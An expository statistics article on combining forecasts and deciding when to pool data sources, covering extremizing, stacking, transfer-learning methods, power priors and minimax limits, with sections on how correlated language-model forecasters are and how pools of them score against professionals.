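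The scoring rule also matters. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Under this score, reporting 94% when the true chance is 80% adds about 40% more to the expected penalty than reporting 80% when the true chance is 94%. Under squared error, the two mistakes add the same amount.

When nobody knows how much evidence two forecasters share, a cautious rule extremizes only slightly. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, test one such rule, which multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by 0.56 and adds the results, so two reports of 80% become 83%.

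### Asking what others will predict

An organiser who can question the forecasters can find out how much evidence they share. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll proposed asking each forecaster for a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts.

Answers to the extra question can distinguish the two cases in the opening example. Forecasters who know that they saw the same evidence would each expect the other to report 80%. If they know that their clues are independent and each right 80% of the time, each would expect the other's report to average about 61%, because the other clue has a 68% chance of pointing towards the event (a report of 80%) and a 32% chance of pointing against it (a report of 20%).

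Palley and Soll's method works for quantities as well as probabilities. Suppose that everyone forecasts by putting weight w on private evidence and 1 − w on shared evidence. Each person's own forecast is also that person's best guess at what the others' private evidence shows. If X is the average forecast and G the average guess about others, then

G = (1 − w) × shared evidence + w × X,

and the average of everyone's private evidence is

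X + (X − G)/w.

For example, suppose a shared report estimates a product's sales at 100, private evidence averages 120, and w is one half. The average forecast is then 110 and the average guess about others' forecasts is 105, so the formula gives 110 + 5/0.5 = 120. With a large crowd, this is close to the best estimate, because chance errors in private evidence largely cancel, whereas an error in the shared report affects everyone. The plain average counts the shared report once for every forecaster.

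The organiser seldom knows w, but w cannot exceed 1, so the smallest justified adjustment is X + (X − G), which gives 115 here. Palley and Soll call this *minimal pivoting*. They tested it in three experiments, one with controlled information and two with real forecasts, and concluded that it can do significantly better than the plain average. It depends on people guessing one another's estimates well, and it can overshoot in a small group. For the two forecasters with independent clues, it would give 99% instead of 94%.

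### Pooling whole distributions

Statistical models often forecast a full range of outcomes, and a linear pool of these forecasts is too spread out for much the same reason. The pool's variance is the weighted average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means around the pool's mean (Wu and Griffin, 2026, *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*). If one model forecasts a temperature of 18°C and another 22°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C, the pool has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2.8°C. The pool widens as the models disagree more, even though forecasters usually seek out different models to reduce error.

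Another method is to average the quantiles, so that the combined forecast's 90th percentile, for example, is the average of the models' 90th percentiles. In the temperature example, if both forecasts are normal, this keeps the standard deviation at 2. The narrower forecast is better if the models are calibrated or underconfident. If they are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width may correct for this.

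Forecasters can also correct the linear pool by using its past results to learn how to stretch or squeeze its probabilities. Wu and Griffin show that the largest possible gain in expected log score depends on how miscalibrated the pool was, so a nearly calibrated pool has little to gain from any correction. A poorly fitting correction can make the forecast worse. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time and applied it to nine exchange rates and American inflation. It generally improved calibration, but it clearly improved accuracy mainly where the original pool had been badly calibrated. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* that the gains from corrected pools have often been modest in practice.

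### Weights when every model may be wrong

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. The forecaster starts with prior weights and multiplies each by the probability the model gave to the observed outcomes. Wu and Griffin point out that this method is optimal only if the true model is among those being averaged. Otherwise, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to whichever wrong model is closest to the truth.

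Suppose it rains on half of all days. Model A gives a 70% chance of rain every day, and model B gives 40%. Both are wrong, but B is closer. After 20 days, 10 of them rainy, weights that started equal are 21% on A and 79% on B. After 100 days, 50 of them rainy, the odds in favour of B are almost 800 to 1. The combined forecast is then about 40%, and more data make it less likely to change.

*Stacking* chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast score best on outcomes that the models were not fitted to. With the log score and two models, it maximises

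Σ log[w f₁(yₜ) + (1 − w) f₂(yₜ)],

where f₁(yₜ) and f₂(yₜ) are the probabilities that the models gave to the outcome on day t. In the rain example, the best weights are one third on A and two thirds on B, which give the correct forecast of 50%. Bayesian averaging asks which model is true, whereas stacking asks which mixture predicts well, and a mixture of two wrong models can predict better than either.

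Stacking weights are estimates, however, so they are subject to the estimation error that the combination puzzle reflects. With 100 days of data, the weight on A has a standard error of about 0.17. If the long-run frequency of rain were 40%, B would be the true model, but stacking would still give A some weight in about half of all 100-day records. Bayesian averaging would settle on B more reliably.

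Both methods also adapt slowly if they weight old and recent data equally. Wu and Griffin describe an earlier study in which weights that could change over time did better in real-time forecasting than equal weights, Bayesian model averaging and fixed weights chosen by log score.

### How alike are language models' forecasts?

Large language models can forecast almost any event that someone can describe in words, and asking several of them takes little effort. But developers train them on much of the same text, so each additional model's forecast may add little new evidence.

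Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without revealing the outcomes in the prompts. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. By the formula for equally good forecasters, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and averaging them cuts the squared error by about 15% compared with a single forecast.

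The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors suggests that their evidence overlaps somewhat, but less than the figure appears to show, because surprises that every forecaster misses also raise the correlation. In the earlier example, the errors of two forecasters with fully independent clues have a correlation of 0.64.

Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is a clearer problem for pooling because their average has the same bias, and extremizing would make it worse wherever the pool was already above 50%.

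In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared the models' probabilities with each other instead of with the outcomes, which avoids the problem of shared surprises. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. All five gathered information with the same kind of system. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini's, while those from Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more.

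They then looked for the most accurate combination of five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model. Of the 101 possible combinations, the best used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They compared it with the best combination that excluded each of these models in turn, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third when the models forecast alone. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding GPT-5 alone or Gemini alone lowered it by less than 0.1.

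A model's value to a pool can therefore differ from its value alone, and a near-duplicate can replace it with little loss of accuracy. The ranking is less certain, because Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and give no margins of error for the differences.

### Combining weaker language models

Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker language models could together match a stronger one. Their data come from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets before the answers are known. They arranged 70 models in 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, and the models in each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In each group, they set aside the most accurate model and tried every pair of the others,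 1,121 pairs in all. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

In the learned pools, each pair of models had its own two weights, which were estimated on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The table shows how often the pairs succeeded.

| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
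|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

The last column is the best evidence that pooling itself helped. Even with equal weights, about two thirds of the pairs were at least as accurate as their better member. The first column makes pooling look more useful than it would be in practice, because a forecaster would have to know in advance which of the 136 pairs in a group of 18 to pick. A pair chosen at random had a 28% chance of matching the best model when combined with a learned linear pool, and a 6% chance when simply averaged. However, Peng and colleagues also chose the best model with hindsight, which made it harder to beat.

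The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could change the overall level of the forecast as well as each model's influence on it. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, turn two reports of 50% into 40%. A learned linear pool can therefore correct models, such as Spiro's, that predict "yes" too often. The learned log-odds pool cannot, because it leaves two reports of 50% at 50% whatever the weights. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two rules, but probably not all of it, because Peng and colleagues found in a control experiment that recalibrating the models individually could not generally account for the gains.

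The random split of the data in the main test may also have favoured learned weights. Some ForecastBench questions combine two events, such as rain in both of two cities, or rain in one but not the other, and these related questions could fall in both halves. The halves also cover the same period, so the test doesn't show how well the weights would work for later questions or newer models.

Adding more models helped little. At least one learned linear pool matched the best model in 11 groups when pools had two members, 12 when they had three, and 11 when they had four or five. For learned log-odds pools, the number rose from 8 with two members to 11 with three, and stayed at 11 with four or five. Pools could also do well without a member that was nearly the best already. In 15 of the 16 groups, at least one learned linear pool of two models came within 5% of the best model's score, although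 neither member did so alone.

### Ten professionals and ten bots

Metaculus regularly compares teams of people and AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so on a typical question the bots gave that outcome a probability about 0.3% lower than the professionals did. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

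The near-tie was between two teams, and a team's score reflects both its members' skill and the benefit of combining their forecasts. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots may therefore have gained more from pooling than the professionals did, but the comparison was not designed to test this, and individual rankings depend partly on luck.

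Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, so it does not choose them with hindsight. This team scored −0.26 against the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means that the larger team gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson found that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the ten. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts, which protects against a few wild guesses but not against a majority of weak forecasters who err in the same direction.

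## Methods for choosing which data sources to pool

Metaculus can choose its ten bots by their scores on other questions. A forecaster choosing datasets rarely has such a record, so they must judge each source mainly by how well it agrees with the few observations of the target.

### Testing before pooling

The traditional approach is to test whether the target and the source have equal parameters, and to pool only if the test finds no significant difference. Statisticians call the resulting estimate a *pre-test estimate*. In the two-sample example, with 10 observations from the target, 90 from the source and a standard deviation of 10, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 3.33. A test at the 5% level therefore excludes the source when the gap exceeds 1.96 × 3.33 = 6.5.

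If the aim is prediction, the test should be whether pooling raises the mean squared error, not whether the sources are equal, because complete pooling lowers the error for any true difference d below 3.33. Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace (1968) proposed such a test in *A Test of the Mean Square Error Criterion for Restrictions in Linear Regression*. For the two averages here, its null hypothesis is that d is at most 3.33. This allows a true difference of up to one standard error, so the critical value is higher than in a test of equality. At the 5% level, it is about 2.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, which corresponds to an observed gap of 8.8.

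The next table gives the mean squared error of each rule, assuming normal data and a known noise variance.

| True difference | Own data | Complete pooling | Pool if gap is below 3.3 | Pool if gap is below 6.5 (equality test) | Pool if gap is below 8.8 (error test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 21 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 7 | 10 | 41 | 12 | 23 | 33 |
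| 10 | 10 | 82 | 11 | 19 | 35 |
| 15 | 10 | 183 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

All three rules do worst when the difference is moderate. When d is 7, pooling quadruples the error, but the equality test accepts the source 44% of the time, compared with almost never when d is 15. The Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace test has a better null hypothesis but does even worse at moderate differences, because the forecaster keeps pooling unless there is strong evidence of harm. The lowest cut-off avoids most of the harm but gives up most of the benefit when the source is accurate.

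With many series, the forecaster also needs many tests. Nibbering and Paap (2019) object in *Panel Forecasting with Asymmetric Grouping* that testing one subgroup after another can add a lot of variance and that the significance level is arbitrary.

### Checking each source on held-out target data

A more direct check is whether adding a source improves predictions of target data that the model has not seen. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, developed such a check for regressions with more predictors than observations. They fit these with the *lasso*, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to zero. Their procedure has four steps:

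1. Divide the target data at random into three equal parts.
2. Fit a lasso to two parts and measure its loss, or prediction error, on the third. Do this three times, holding out a different part each time, and call the average loss L₀.
3. For each source k, repeat step 2 with that source's data added to the two training parts, and call the average loss Lₖ.
4. Keep source k if Lₖ − L₀ ≤ C × max(σ̂, 0.01), where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the three losses from step 2 and C is a constant that the forecaster chooses.

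Tian and Feng proved that, under certain conditions, the procedure separates useful sources from harmful ones as the samples grow. *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) extends it to predictors that share common factors. The forecaster must preprocess such predictors, and does so separately for the training and held-out data to keep the two independent.

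With little target data, the tolerance in step 4 can be very wide. Suppose the target in the two-sample example has nine observations. Adding a source that is off by 5 raises the expected squared error on held-out data from 117 to 123. But each of the three losses averages only three squared errors, so their standard deviation is typically near 90, and with C = 1 the forecaster would usually keep the source. The method was designed for larger samples, where the losses are less noisy.

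### Pooling first, then correcting

Tian and Feng do not simply pool the sources they keep. They follow a two-step method from Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*. The forecaster first fits a lasso to the target and the chosen sources together, which gives rough coefficients w. The forecaster then uses the target data alone to find the corrections δ that minimise

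(target's average squared error with coefficients w + δ) + λ Σ|δⱼ|.

The final coefficients are w + δ. The penalty sets most of the corrections in δ to zero, so only the few coefficients that clearly differ have to be estimated from the target data.

*Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage* (Jamshidian and Telesca, 2025) gives error rates for a Bayesian version of this model. The squared error of each step is roughly proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients divided by the number of observations. Suppose that 10 of 200 predictors matter, and that the target has 100 observations and the sources have 1,000. Using the target alone gives 10/100 = 0.1. If the sources differ from the target in two coefficients, the two steps give 10/1,100 + 2/100 = 0.029. If they differ in ten, the result is 0.109, so pooling no longer helps.

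The correction also never removes the whole difference between the pooled data and the target. Suppose the forecaster is estimating a single mean, the pooled average is 104.5, the target's average is 100, and the penalty shrinks any correction by 2. The correction is then −2.5 instead of −4.5, and the estimate is 102. If the pooled average were 101.5, there would be no correction, because the difference would be less than 2.

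Li and colleagues propose a version called *Trans-Lasso* for forecasters who don't know which sources are useful. It applies the two steps to several candidate sets of sources and combines the results, so the estimate does not depend on a single choice. They found that it improved predictions of gene expression in one tissue by using data from other tissues.

### Borrowing part of a source

The forecaster can also take only some of a source's observations. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, add source observations to a linear model in small batches. For each batch they estimate the *transfer gain*, which is the target's prediction error with its own data minus its error with the borrowed observations included. They choose the batch with the best score and accept it only if

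estimated gain − α × standard error of the estimate

is positive. If the 90 source observations in the two-sample example formed a single batch and α were zero, the forecaster would accept them when the gap was below √2 × 3.33 = 4.7. This lies between the first two cut-offs in the table above.

Cherkaoui and colleagues prove that a cautious version of the rule limits the risk of negative transfer. Keeping that risk below 5% requires an α of about 4.4, but they used 0.01 in all their experiments. The results therefore show how well the estimated gain works but provide little evidence about the guarantee.

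In simulations with 50 predictors, their method did no worse on average than an estimate from the target's data alone. It stopped borrowing from the source when the source differed too much from the target or had data about as noisy as the target's. On two real datasets, most of the methods they compared did about as well as an estimate from the target's data alone, and the main benefit was avoiding the large errors of complete pooling. Their method needs a validation sample, typically about 50 target observations, which a forecaster with a short record may not have.

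### A separate group for each target

Whether to pool can depend on which series is being predicted. Suppose shops A and B each have ten weeks of sales, and their true means differ by 5. The weekly noise has a standard deviation of 10 at shop A and 20 at shop B. Estimating both means by the average of all twenty weeks gives a mean squared error of 18.75 for each shop. Using only a shop's own data gives 10 for A and 40 for B, so pooling helps only for B. Sorting the shops into groups cannot pool the data for B alone, because A and B must be either in the same group or in different ones.

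Nibbering and Paap choose a separate group for each target. They fit a pooled regression to every possible group that contains the target, leaving out one target observation at a time, and select the group that best predicts the left-out observations. With ten series there are 512 groups to try for each target, but with 50 series there are more than 500 trillion. For large panels, they rank the series by how well each one's coefficients predict the target's data, then try the best one, the best two and so on.

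The simulation used ten series of 20 periods each, and the predictors explained 90% of the variation. The table shows each method's error divided by the error of separate regressions.

| Coefficients | Complete pooling | One set of groups for all series | Separate group for each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Weakly different | 8.84 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Strongly different | 7.79 | 1.90 | 0.66 |
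| Different for every series | 10.84 | 1.96 | 0.69 |

In the first row, searching for the best group to pool hurts. The series are identical, so pooling them all is best, but with only 20 observations some smaller group often looks better by chance. In the other rows, the flexible choice is clearly the safest.

Nibbering and Paap also forecast the ratio of debt to the market value of assets for 172 American firms from 1989 to 2003. Compared with using each firm's own data, choosing a separate group for each firm reduced the error by 7.5%, while using a single set of groups raised it by 5.5% and pooling all the firms raised it by 20%. The separate groups were small, with a median of seven firms for the 1989 forecasts, and some firms' forecasts used only their own data.

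### Discounting a source in advance

Clinical researchers often have data from earlier trials and want to use them without counting them fully. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raise the source's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ (target likelihood) × (source likelihood)ᵃ × (initial prior).

The discount a works the same way as the power γ in semi-modular inference. When estimating a mean, n₁ source observations count as a·n₁, so with n₀ target observations the source gets a weight of a·n₁/(n₀ + a·n₁). With a = 0.1, the 90 source observations count as nine and get a weight of 0.47. The mean squared error is then 3.0 if the source is accurate, 8.6 if it is off by 5 and 25 if it is off by 10. A fixed discount works well when source and target differ slightly, but it doesn't adjust when they differ more.

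The researcher can estimate *a*, but a single source provides little evidence about it. Even if the two averages agreed exactly, the data would make *a* = 1 only about 1.4 times as plausible as *a* = 0.1.

A *robust mixture prior* does respond to conflict. Schmidli and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, use

prior = v × (prior based on the sources) + (1 − v) × (vague prior).

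After the trial, the weights change according to how well each part predicted the new data. In the two-sample example, suppose v is one half and the vague part carries as much information as one observation. The weight on the source-based part then rises to 76% if the averages agree, but is 53% if they differ by 5 and 5% if they differ by 10. The prior therefore protects well against obvious conflicts but much less against moderate ones.

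Regulators care about conflict because a biased source can make an ineffective treatment look effective. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration allows borrowing from earlier studies and accepts that a somewhat higher false-positive rate may be appropriate when justified. In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drugs and biological products.

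### Averaging over possible groupings

Cahoy and Sedransk (2022), in *Combining Data from Surveys and Related Sources*, describe *uncertain pooling*, which considers every way of dividing the datasets into groups. Three surveys, for example, can all be grouped together, all be kept separate, or be split into a pair and a single survey in three ways. Within a group, each survey's figure moves towards the group average by the empirical Bayes weight, V/(V + A), where V is the survey's sampling variance and A is now the variance of true values within a group. The final estimate averages over all the groupings, weighted by their probabilities. A grouping is more probable if the surveys within each group agree closely, and each extra group multiplies the grouping's probability by a penalty of e^(−1/2).

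Cahoy and Sedransk applied this to three estimates of the share of adults without health insurance in Dixie County, Florida: 25.4%, 36.1% and 35.9%. The probability that all three belonged in one group was at most 0.1%. When the second and third estimates had equal standard errors, the probability that only those two belonged together was 62%. Combining them gave an estimate of 36.0% and reduced the standard error of the second estimate from 2.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Treating all three as one group gave a common mean of 29%, about 4 points above the first estimate and 7 points below the other two.

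This gain in precision is probably overstated. The second and third estimates came from the same telephone survey, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The third also had no published standard error, so Cahoy and Sedransk assumed one.

Another simulation used three surveys. The first was noisy, with a true value of 27.6% and a standard error of 6 points. The second was precise and had the same true value, while the third was precise but had a different one. When the third survey's true value was 33.3%, the typical estimate was 29.2% for the noisy survey and 27.5% for the second. The noisy survey had a 40% probability of belonging with the second survey and a 28% probability of belonging with the third. Its margin of error still fell by 27%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time.

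Jamshidian and Telesca apply a similar approach to regression. They assign each source a probability of being useful and average their estimate over the possible sets of useful sources. They argue that choosing one set and then treating it as known makes margins of error too narrow in small samples. In simulations with ten sources, their method often predicted better than Trans-Lasso and Tian and Feng's procedure, particularly when many sources were useful.

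### The information-sharing dial

The dial of Hector and Martin, mentioned earlier, is a number λ that controls how far a regression moves towards a source's estimate. For a single mean,

estimate = (target average + λ × source average)/(1 + λ),

so λ = 0 ignores the source and λ = 1 gives the two averages equal weight. In regression, the weights also depend on how informative the predictors are in each dataset. Hector and Martin treat the source's estimate as fixed and choose the λ that minimises the estimated mean squared error. This requires an estimate of the squared difference, for which they subtract the expected noise from the squared gap. If the result is negative, they use the squared gap itself.

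For a single mean, this last step can nearly double a source's weight when the source looks slightly worse. In the two-sample example, the source's weight is 0.51 at a gap of 3.1 and 0.98 at a gap of 3.2.

Hector and Martin compared the dial with other methods on simulated regressions with 11 coefficients, each differing from the source's estimate by 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows 100 times the total mean squared error.

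| Source observations | Target observations | Own data | Complete pooling | Trans-Lasso | Tian and Feng | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 17.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.22 | 6.93 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.10 |

The setting does not suit the two lasso methods, because no coefficient is zero and every coefficient differs a little. In two of the three rows, Tian and Feng's procedure did worse than using only the target's own data.

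The dial also worked well when the datasets conflicted severely. In a logistic regression with 500 observations in each dataset and one coefficient that differed by 2 between datasets, complete pooling gave an error of 259 on the same scale. The dial gave 5.21, slightly below the 5.37 from using the target's data alone.

The method's margins of error are less reliable. In the simulations with 50 target observations, the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient only 88–90% of the time. Hector and Martin show that, for linear regression with normal errors, fully correcting the interval for bias gives the same interval as using the target data alone.

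### Ten sources that err in the same direction

Suppose the forecaster has ten target observations and ten sources with 90 observations each, and every source is too high by 5. For any one source, an equality test would miss this difference about two times in three.

Ten sources make the bias hardly any easier to detect than one. The gap between the target's average and the average of all 900 source observations has a standard error of 3.18, compared with 3.33 for a single source, because nearly all the noise comes from the target. The results of the ten tests are also highly correlated, because each test compares a source with the same target average, and if that average happens to be high, most of the sources pass.

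Pooling is harmful here because the differences are all in the same direction. If the ten differences were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, they would largely cancel, and complete pooling would have an expected error of 2.6. When all ten are +5, the error is 24.6. Nibbering and Paap's formula for the error of a group has a separate term for biases that reinforce each other, but their ranking for large panels leaves that term out. Simulations can also omit this case. In Jamshidian and Telesca's simulations, each source differs from the target in randomly chosen coefficients out of 200, so the sources' errors seldom coincide.

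The table compares the methods when the sources are accurate and when they are all off by 5. Unless noted otherwise, the four methods listed just before the best weight treat the ten sources as one combined source.

| Method | Error if sources are accurate | Error if all are off by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own data | 10 | 10 |
| Complete pooling | 0.1 | 25 |
| Test each source at the 5% level and pool those that pass | 1.1 | 22 |
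| Pool all ten if the estimated gain is positive | 5.8 | 16 |
| Pool all ten, then correct (penalty of one standard error) | 1.6 | 13 |
| Power prior, each source counted as 9 observations | 0.2 | 20 |
| Power prior, all sources together counted as 9 observations | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Robust mixture prior, v = 0.5 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Information-sharing dial | 3.7 | 12 |
| Best weight, if the bias were known | 0.1 | 7.2 |

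Testing each source separately offers little protection, because about 84% of the time at least one source passes and then outweighs the ten target observations. Tian and Feng's check would also usually keep the sources, so the result would depend on the correction step.

Discounting each source separately has a similar weakness when the sources share a bias. Counting one source as nine observations gave an error of 8.6, lower than the own-data estimate's. Ten such sources together count as 90 observations, and the error rises to 20. Guarding against the shared bias requires discounting the sources as a group.

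Uncertain pooling also favours borrowing more strongly as sources are added. If every grouping is equally likely beforehand, the target has a 50% chance of standing alone with one source, but only 17% with ten. Agreement among the sources can make this worse in any model that treats the target as another member of the same population, because the model will estimate that true values vary little.

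At worst, the mixture prior and the dial raise the error to about 20% above the own-data error, and both reduce it greatly when the sources are accurate. Only the group-wide discount and the best weight do better than the target's own data in both columns, and the best weight requires knowing the bias. The forecaster has to set the discount in advance, based on how large a bias they believe the sources might share.

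## What no method of choosing sources can guarantee

In the ten-source example, every method did clearly worse than the best weight in at least one of the two cases. Several recent theorems establish how large this shortfall must be even for the best possible method.

### The cost of adaptation

The oracle in these theorems is given each source's distance from the target but not the direction, because with both it could subtract the bias. The theorems measure its performance by the *minimax risk*, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve given those distances.

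Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, derive this risk for estimating d parameters (d no longer stands for a difference between means). Up to a constant factor, it is the smallest value of

dσ²/N + h²

over all the groups of datasets that include the target. Here N is the number of observations in the group, σ² is the noise variance and h is the distance from the target to the furthest source in the group.

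A forecaster who doesn't know the distances will do worse than the oracle for some sets of distances. A method's *cost of adaptation* is the largest ratio of its worst-case error to the oracle's, over all possible sets of distances. The intrinsic cost is the lowest cost that any method can achieve. If the intrinsic cost is 100, then for every method there is some set of distances where its worst-case error is at least 100 times the oracle's.

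### A few good sources among many poor ones

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, studied classification, where the forecaster predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether a borrower will default. They chose a setting that seems to favour pooling, in which the same prediction rule is best for the target and every source. The sources differ only in how informative their data are about that rule.

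A simplified version of their argument shows why this isn't enough. Suppose the forecaster must choose between two rules. There are 100 good sources, each with two observations that favour the right rule, and 40,000 poor sources, each with two observations that favour one rule or the other at random. An oracle needs only one good source to find the answer.

A forecaster who can't tell the sources apart has to count how many favour each rule. About half of the poor sources have one observation for each rule, so they favour neither. Roughly 10,000 have two observations for the right rule and 10,000 have two for the wrong rule, but chance typically makes these numbers differ by about 140. That can outweigh the 100 good sources, and the majority favours the wrong rule about 24% of the time. With four times as many poor sources, this rises to 36%. Examining individual sources doesn't help, because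 a good source looks the same as a poor one whose two observations happen to agree.

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that, with enough sources, no method can guarantee that error falls faster than it would using the target's data alone. Yet a forecaster with a ranking of the sources by relevance could make the error as small as desired. N sources can form 2ᴺ groups, but a ranking leaves only about N to consider: the best source, the best two, and so on. For each of these groups, their method keeps all the rules that fit the pooled data almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks any rule kept for every group, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how many of the top-ranked sources are useful.

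The ranking can contain mistakes, since swapping two sources does no harm if both belong in the best group or both outside it. A rough ranking may be available when a population changes gradually, because recent data are usually more relevant than old data.

The theorem depends on poor sources vastly outnumbering good ones. Pooling everything works well in this setting if a fixed share of all observations comes from good sources. The theorem also requires each source to have fewer than 2/β − 1 observations, where β runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when labels are less noisy. At β = 0.5, that means at most two observations per source. A forecaster with more observations from each source might therefore be able to identify the good sources.

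In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved that matching the oracle can be impossible no matter how many observations, n, each source has. In their version, all the sources are noisy, but some are slightly less so. However, their proof requires at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources. At β = 0.5, this is 3,125 sources if each has five observations, and 10 billion if each has ten. When there are few sources relative to the number of observations in each, pooling them comes close to the oracle. Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens in between, so little follows from either theorem for a forecaster with a dozen sources that share the same best rule.

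### With one source, the oracle has little advantage

In Chakraborty and Maity's setting, the sources' parameter values can differ from the target's, as in most of the earlier examples. With only one source, a forecaster can still match the oracle up to logarithmic factors.

If the source is off by too little for the forecaster to detect in the target data, pooling adds some bias. The oracle doesn't know the direction of this bias either, so it can avoid the bias only by dropping the source and using the own-data estimate, which has a larger error. If the source is off by a lot, the forecaster can detect this in the target data, and both the forecaster and the oracle ignore the source.

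The logarithm comes from the difficulty of setting a cut-off. Suppose there are 10 target observations and 990 from an accurate source, all with a standard deviation of 10. The best weight gives a mean squared error of 0.1. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the source one time in twenty, which raises the error to 2.9. Moving the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.5 standard errors reduces this to 0.17. But if the source is off by 10, the stricter cut-off gives an error more than seven times that of the best weight. As the source gains observations, the best weight's error falls, so wrong rejections increase the error by a larger factor and the cut-off has to rise, though only slowly.

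Margins of error are harder to improve than estimates. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) studied how to combine a randomised trial with a large set of non-randomised patient records in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*. Their estimate of the treatment's effect is nearly as accurate as the oracle's, even though it uses no knowledge of the bias in the records. But an interval that is valid whatever the bias can be shorter than the trial's own interval by at most a constant factor. Shortening it further requires strong prior knowledge that the bias is small.

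### With two sources, the forecaster must also know which to trust

Suppose a forecaster has 10 target observations with a standard deviation of 10, and two sources with 1,000 observations each. Source A's average is close to 100 and source B's is close to 103. One source has the same true mean as the target, but the forecaster doesn't know which.

An oracle that knows which source is accurate pools it with the target and has a mean squared error of about 0.1. A forecaster has to choose between the sources using the target data, whose average has a standard error of 3.16, larger than the gap of 3 between the sources. Choosing the source closer to that average picks the wrong one about 32% of the time and gives an error of about 3. Using the midpoint of the two sources gives about 2.3. Without knowing which source is accurate, no method can guarantee an error below about 1.8, 18 times the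 oracle's.

More source data make this ratio worse. With 100,000 observations per source, the oracle's error falls to 0.001, but the forecaster's error still can't go below 1.8. This is because the forecaster can use the extra data to estimate each source more precisely, but not to tell which one resembles the target.

Chakraborty and Maity use pairs of situations like this, with the roles of the two sources reversed, to prove their main result. For any fixed number of sources, two or more, with n observations each and n₀ target observations, the intrinsic cost is of order

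n/(dn₀)

once this exceeds 1. Confusing two sources that the target data can barely distinguish costs an error of about σ²/n₀. An oracle with an accurate source has an error of about dσ²/n, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the formula. With more parameters, the oracle's own error is larger, so the same confusion matters less by comparison.

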